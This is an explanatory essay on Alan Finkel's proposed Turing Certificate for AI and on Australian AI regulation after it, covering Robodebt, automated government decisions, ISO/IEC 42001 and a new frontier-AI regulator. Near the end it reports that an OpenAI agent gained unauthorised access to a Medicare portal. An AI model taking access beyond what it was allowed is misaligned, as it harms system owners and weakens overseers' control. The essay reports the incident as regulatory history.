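The Digital Industry Group also questioned whether certification would lead the public to make better decisions. Evidence on Fair Trade coffee, whose label Finkel took as his model, is somewhat encouraging. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira (2015) ran an experiment in 26 American supermarkets and found that sales of the two most popular bulk coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a dummy label. Some people will also pay the premium Finkel was counting on. When the price of the labelled coffee went up, buyers of the more expensive coffee mostly stayed with it, while buyers of the cheaper one were much more likely to switch.

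Apps differ from coffee in ways that weaken the comparison. Many apps are free, so there is no price to add a premium to, and a person whose friends all use one messaging service can't easily switch to a more ethical rival.

Research on AI labels has given mixed results. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it. The effect was larger in high-stakes situations, which is a problem for Finkel's proposal because he had ruled the certificate out there. Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the issuing institution. Both studies recorded what people said in a survey, so they are weaker evidence than supermarket sales. Still, the second suggests that Finkel's unnamed expert body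 was a more important detail than he implied.

Greater trust is also no benefit if the product does not deserve it. Benjamin Edelman (2011) compared websites that carried TRUSTe's seal with websites that did not, and found the certified ones more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. He argued that dubious sites have the most to gain from a seal, and a lax certifier grants them one. A rival seal with somewhat stricter rules did slightly better. This is the strongest evidence for the industry group's scepticism. A laxly awarded Turing Stamp would probably have been worse than none, but Edelman's finding does not count against the independent audits that Finkel had insisted on.

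### Finkel's later speeches

Finkel did not mention the certificate in October 2019, when he spoke to a summit of research universities at Monash (Finkel, 2019, *Go8 Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Commercialisation Summit Opening Keynote*). He said that innovation in AI must never surpass "the primacy of human rights", and attacked a Google patent for sensors that could monitor a home closely enough to work out which book someone was reading in bed. He also discussed the Victorian IVF law, which he had left out of his July 2018 speech, and traced it to a committee under the Monash law professor Louis Waller, who took on the task of designing the law in 1982.

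Four weeks later Finkel spoke to judges of the Federal Court and again did not mention the certificate. In *Can natural law underpin artificial intelligence*, he told them that ambiguity over the principles governing AI "threatens our way of life", because people need to know what legal protection they have. Sadler's *Alan Finkel on AI ethics and law* reported the remark alongside criticism that the government's new voluntary ethics framework was "fluffy" and a public relations exercise.

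Much of the address concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. Finkel said it had rated black defendants at double their actual risk. The news organisation ProPublica had reported a slightly different finding, that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Finkel argued that judges are biased too, but that their biases average out across thousands of them, whereas one dominant program would spread a single bias everywhere. He proposed preventing any risk assessment tool from gaining more than a small share of the market.

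This works only if the tools are biased in different directions. Ten programs trained on the same arrest records may well share the same bias. A fairer program in another courtroom also doesn't help a defendant whom one program wrongly rates as dangerous. The remedy also conflicts with certification, which is meant to draw buyers towards approved products and could leave a few vendors with most of the market.

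Finkel returned to the certificate in August 2020, in what he expected to be his last major speech on AI as Chief Scientist. He traced his spectrum of rules back to a conference in 2017, and said he had recommended the certificate in several speeches and raised it with Standards Australia, the country's main standards body. He said "some tentative steps in the right direction" had followed, but did not name them. He repeated that the scheme would suit only low-risk consumer technologies, but still wanted both governments and consumers to reward companies that earned the certificate. He did not address who would pay the auditors or how they would keep pace with updates.

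### Two meanings of artificial intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Stoljar of the Australian National University also criticised the speech, arguing in the November 2020 issue of *Sentry*, a magazine of the university staff union, that the certificate conflates two notions of AI. Stoljar (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began with Finkel's description of the field's aim as producing human intelligence "without the blood, tissue, and goo".

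One notion of artificial intelligence is psychological. It holds that people can think and speak because they have certain computational systems, so a machine with the same systems would have the same abilities. Stoljar thought this raised a new moral challenge, but not a pressing one, because such a machine was possible in principle but extremely remote. The other notion is technological and covers machines that mimic what people do, such as driverless cars and systems that analyse medical data. In his view, these raise pressing but familiar questions, since people were fighting the dehumanising effects of machinery long before Turing. He cited Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*.

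In *Overcoming our mistrust of robots in our homes and workplaces* (2018), Alan Finkel, Australia's Chief Scientist, called for rules that let us trust AI "just as they allow us to trust our fellow humans". Stoljar replied that nobody needs such rules yet if Finkel meant psychological AI, and that if he meant technological AI, the question is whether to trust the people who make and use it. He added that a certificate of this kind "may be helpful" all the same.

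The criticism applies more to Finkel's language than to his scheme, because the company audit already directed trust towards the people who make the product. Stoljar's division also leaves out machines that do what people do by quite different means, and do it well enough to raise questions Chaplin never had to consider. The Commission had noted in the Issues Paper that even the people who build an algorithm may not fully understand how it reaches a result. An honest and careful company can therefore be wrong about its own product, which is a good reason to test the product too.

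## The Commission's 2021 report and what government did next

The Commission released the project's Final Report in May 2021, two months after Edward Santow sent it to the Attorney-General. In its launch announcement, *Australians Deserve Technology that Protects Human Rights* (2021), the Commission called for "far-reaching changes". Fifteen of the report's 38 recommendations concern access to technology for people with disability, and most of the rest deal with AI. *Human rights meet artificial intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, described the recommendations as "reasonably moderate" compared with some overseas plans for regulating digital platforms.

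### Certification becomes a job for a taskforce

Farthing and colleagues discussed Finkel's Turing Stamp and supported voluntary standards and certification for AI-informed decision making, but did not adopt his scheme. Recommendation 14 asked the government to convene a taskforce to advise on certification, human rights by design and "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. The taskforce would consider much the same questions that Finkel's proposal had raised in 2018: whether the standards should have legal force, whether there should be a certification scheme at all, and whether industry should run it alone or with legislation to support it.

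Certification now depended on the government setting up the taskforce and on a decision about who would lead it. The Commission wanted an independent body to do so and suggested the AI Safety Commissioner, an office that did not exist either. As in the 2019 proposal, the taskforce's subject excluded most of the products Finkel had in mind, such as voice assistants, so its members would have had no reason to write standards for them.

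Finkel's idea of using the government's buying power fared better. Recommendation 16 would change procurement rules so that any AI decision tool the federal government bought had to be designed and developed to protect human rights. Under Recommendation 17, an expert body would advise on ways to reward companies for good human oversight, such as certification and procurement.

The government had already funded Standards Australia in 2019 to consult on AI, which led to a "roadmap" for developing standards, published in March 2020. This may be one of the "tentative steps" that Finkel mentioned that August, since he had raised the certificate with the same organisation. However, the roadmap did not contain a standard that auditors could certify against.

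### Ethics and the law

Farthing and colleagues were much firmer about the limits of ethics codes. They wanted any ethical framework for AI to supplement the law rather than replace it, to be consistent with human rights law, and to be practical enough for engineers to use. They cited a 2018 experiment in which Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling participants to consider their profession's code of ethics "had no observed effect" on their decisions.

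That experiment is evidence against codes that people merely read, but it provides little evidence about a standard that outside auditors enforce, which Finkel proposed to address the same weakness. A Turing Certificate could meet all three of the Commission's conditions, as long as nobody treated it as a defence. A bank that had wrongly refused someone a loan, for example, could not use its certificate to justify the refusal.

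The Commission's main safeguards were therefore binding. Recommendation 5 would bar government from making any administrative decision, with or without AI, if it could not generate reasons or a technical explanation for the person affected. Companies would face a milder rule under Recommendation 13. If a lender told a court that its model was too complicated to explain, the court could draw an adverse inference about how the lender had reached its decision. Such explanations are often possible. In a consumer law case against the hotel website Trivago, four computer scientists explained to the Federal Court how the site's algorithm produced its recommendations.

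Recommendation 20 repeated the 2019 proposal for a moratorium on facial recognition in significant decisions and extended it to other biometric technology and high-risk uses such as policing. The moratorium addresses Aunty Rosa's fear of constant monitoring more directly than anything in Finkel's speech, because it would stop some uses of the technology outright instead of holding an official accountable for them.

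### Tracing a decision and remaking it

Recommendation 8 is the closest equivalent to the Golden Rule. It would give people a right to merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision, generally before an independent tribunal. In merits review, the tribunal re-examines the facts and can substitute its own decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful, and usually sends an unlawful one back for the agency to make again.

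Under the Golden Rule, the woman whose welfare payment falls by $150 a fortnight has an official to blame. With merits review, a tribunal could read her payslips, find that she had reported her income correctly and restore the payment, without her having to prove that any official had behaved badly. But merits review happens only after the payment is cut, and only for people who apply. The Golden Rule sets a condition on cutting the payment in the first place, so the two work better together.

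There is also a legal reason to keep a human involved. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 tax case, a taxpayer relied on a letter that an official had produced with a computer program. The Full Federal Court held by majority that the letter was not a reviewable decision, because a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward sign of it. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must reflect how agencies now make decisions. On the majority's reasoning, citizens might lose part of their right to challenge a result if an agency removed human thought from the process. The Commission proposed changing the statute on written reasons so that "decision" expressly includes automated decisions.

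Some organisations opposed new rights to human review. The Commonwealth Bank, the Actuaries Institute and the New South Wales information and privacy regulator warned that human intervention can add errors. This objection is fair when an officer overrules a sound calculation on instinct, but weaker when the reviewer is a tribunal, which hears evidence from both sides and has to give reasons for its decision. In a 2020 poll for the Commission, 87% of respondents thought it important to be able to appeal a government decision they disagreed with or thought unlawful.

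### Finkel's influence

Farthing and colleagues thanked Finkel and the other members of the Expert Reference Group for peer review and advice, so he could have influenced any chapter. His influence is likely but hard to separate from everyone else's, because the published text does not record which member suggested what.

The similarities are weak evidence of Finkel's influence because most of the shared ideas were already in circulation. The Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, had reported on automated assistance in government decisions in 2004, long before Pezzullo stated the Golden Rule. European data protection law already let people ask for human intervention in significant automated decisions. A mixture of law, co-regulation and self-regulation was standard Australian policy by the 1990s. Only the Turing Stamp clearly came from Finkel, and the Commission left its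 design to others.

### A report without a formal reply

The government had not responded to the Final Report by March 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*, and it appears not to have formally responded by December 2026. It did not have to respond, but without a response, ministers have never had to say which recommendations they reject.

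Some of the Commission's ideas have become law anyway. In 2024, Parliament created a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, as Recommendation 21 had asked, and it took effect in June 2025. The Australian Law Reform Commission had recommended the same right in 2014, so the Human Rights Commission deserves only part of the credit.

The same 2024 Act requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026, as the Attorney-General's Department noted in a submission. This only partly meets Recommendations 3 and 10, under which agencies and companies would tell each affected person that they had used AI. A rejected loan applicant may learn from the policy that the bank automates some lending decisions, but not whether it automated the decision on her application.

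Santow and two colleagues at the University of Technology Sydney published a model law on facial recognition in 2022, after he had left the Commission. No Australian parliament appears to have enacted it, and governments did not adopt the moratorium.

### Robodebt

The strongest evidence about the Golden Rule comes from Robodebt, the welfare debt scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what the person had reported while receiving benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

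Averaging went wrong for anyone whose earnings were uneven. Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. His annual earnings were $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would record $1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight he was on benefits. Staff had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

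The Royal Commission that reported in July 2023 found the scheme unlawful. The scheme had affected more than 400,000 people, and the government agreed to a settlement worth about $1.8 billion in repayments, cancelled debts and compensation. Ministers and senior officials had been formally responsible throughout, and investigators could trace the decisions to them. In 2024, almost five years after the scheme ended, the Public Service Commissioner found that twelve current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Read literally, the Golden Rule could have been satisfied while the government issued the debts, because each loss could "ultimately" be linked to somebody.

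Robodebt also shows a weakness in Recommendation 8. Merits review was available, and in 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that income averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor stopped using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not know about them. Merits review helps the people who use it, but correcting a faulty system requires someone with the power to stop it for everyone.

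The Royal Commission recommended two measures that would address this. One was a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with clear routes to review and published information about how the systems work. The other was a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In 2023 the government agreed only to consider the framework, Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* quoted a similar promise of "considering" a new body or a wider role for an existing one.

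### The unfinished reform of automated decisions

The framework has moved slowly. The Attorney-General's Department set out options for consultation in *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the department's August 2025 summary, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. The department received 20 short survey responses and more than 40 submissions. In July 2026, six ministers included the framework in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* but gave no date for a bill.

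Since September 2024, a Digital Transformation Agency policy has required most government agencies to name an official accountable for carrying out the government's AI policy and to publish a statement on how they use AI. The requirement to name an official resembles the Golden Rule, but that official answers for the agency's compliance, not for a particular person's payment.

Aged care has since shown why that is inadequate, because a human decision-maker who cannot change a result can do almost nothing for the applicant. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported in September 2026 that an automated tool had determined older people's support packages for most of a year. Staff could not override results they believed were wrong. The independent MP Kate Chaney said the government had acted only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and that its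 fix covered only results that were "clearly incorrect".

Chaney introduced a private member's bill that would require agencies to disclose their use of automation, let humans override high-risk decisions and give people a right to a fast review. Such bills rarely pass without government support. The government had promised safeguards in July, although The Medical Republic wrote that it had still not committed to any. Chaney was right that no law had followed. The Australian Human Rights Commission was still warning in 2026 that government decisions made with AI lacked legislative safeguards.

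### The guardrails of 2024

The government proposed binding rules for AI in the wider economy but later abandoned them. In September 2024 the industry department published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" on matters such as risk management, testing, record-keeping and ways for people to challenge an outcome. On the same day it proposed making ten very similar guardrails compulsory for high-risk AI.

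Nine of the ten guardrails were essentially the same in both versions. The tenth compulsory guardrail required a conformity assessment, a check that the system met the rules. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could carry it out. The voluntary version replaced this with advice to consult the people affected. The government had kept something like Finkel's audit for high-risk systems, for which he thought a voluntary certificate was unsuitable, and left it out for everything else.

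The compulsory guardrails never reached Parliament. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended that ministers pause them until reviews had found gaps in existing law. In October the National AI Centre replaced the voluntary standard with shorter guidance on six practices. The Guardian's *Labor Rejects Standalone AI Legislation* (2025) reported that the new National AI Plan would rely on existing laws. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, said the government was reviewing the rules on health care and medical software and considering reforms on algorithmic bias. The Australian Government kept to this approach in its March 2026 response to a Senate committee on AI.

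Finkel had also argued against expecting a single AI law, but he wanted a full range of rules, with binding ones wherever the potential harm was serious. When the government decided against a single law in 2025, it had not finished the other rules.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the missing trustmark

No Australian AI trustmark for consumers appears to exist, though the government lets accredited digital identity services display a trustmark. Parliament preferred compulsory rules for the voice assistants that Finkel wanted to certify. Since March 2026, makers of most internet-connected household devices have had to avoid universal default passwords, provide a way to report security flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. These rules make smart speakers harder to break into but don't govern what manufacturers do with the recordings.

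The closest working equivalent to the Turing Certificate is certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, which Standards Australia adopted soon afterwards. To be certified, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibility for it, assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, and keep correcting what goes wrong. An independent auditor checks whether it does. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and other large AI companies hold one.

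Much of this matches what Finkel described in 2018. Joining is voluntary, and outside auditors return regularly to look at the business instead of a single version of its software. The standard also belongs to the same tradition of management standards as the ISO 9000 family, which he credited with improving Axon.

ISO/IEC 42001 differs from Finkel's standard mostly in what a buyer can learn from the certificate. It requires a company to have a sound process for dealing with risks, but leaves it considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. If the maker of a voice assistant began sending transcripts to advertisers, an auditor could ask whether it had assessed the effect on families and who had approved the change, but would have no rule that forbade it. Finkel's standard was meant to supply such rules, and his auditors would have examined the product as well.

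Shoppers are also unlikely to see the certificate. International rules for certification bodies bar companies from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging in a way that suggests the product itself is certified. This is sensible because the product has not been certified, but it means that the certificate is mainly seen by corporate and government purchasers, who can ask for the paperwork. Finkel's hope that suppliers would seek certification to win contracts has therefore come closer to being realised than his idea that customers would choose an app by its stamp.

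### An institute, then a regulator

The government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Australian Government, 2025) gave it the task of evaluating new AI capabilities, sharing information and supporting timely action on risks. Hill (2025) reported that the institute would work directly with regulators. By July 2026 it had begun safety tests of the most advanced AI models and had finished a project on the risks of several AI agents interacting.

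Two of the institute's functions, monitoring AI and helping regulators understand it, overlap with those the Commission proposed for the AI Safety Commissioner. But the institute is part of the industry department, while the Commissioner would have been an independent statutory office with a duty to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable people. The Commissioner would also have advised Parliament, audited the government's own use of AI and told companies how to comply with the law. The institute's published work tends to focus on how powerful models behave, so it would be little help to someone disputing an aged-care assessment.

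In July 2026 ministers also promised a digital duty of care for technology companies, further privacy reform and a look at new consumer risks. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, welcomed the "renewed energy". The same month, the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests* announced national standards for AI, with legislation expected in early 2027, although the most detailed requirements concerned data centres' use of power and water.

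Finkel returned to the subject that August in his *Guardian* article, which proposed three laws for AI modelled on Asimov's. He had spent much of his time since 2020 on energy policy, and the article is his most prominent statement on AI regulation since leaving office. It concerns the danger that machines may stop obeying people. Neither the Turing Certificate nor the Golden Rule addresses this danger, since both rely on somebody remaining in control.

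On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal, but the company did not tell the government until September. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent its notice to a generic public inbox. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. A rapid review made 18 recommendations, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all of them on 10 November, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

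Albanese also announced a regulator for frontier AI companies. According to So, it was already established, but Xinhua reported that it would need legislation. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) called it a plan whose penalties the government had yet to detail. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and quickly report incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

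The regulator would have more power than the Commission's proposed AI Safety Commissioner, whose functions did not include imposing penalties, but it would cover much less. It would not cover a bank that used an ordinary scoring program to refuse loans, or a welfare agency. The November plan would also require frontier companies to let independent assessors evaluate their most powerful models. Finkel had wanted voluntary outside audits for the least dangerous AI products.
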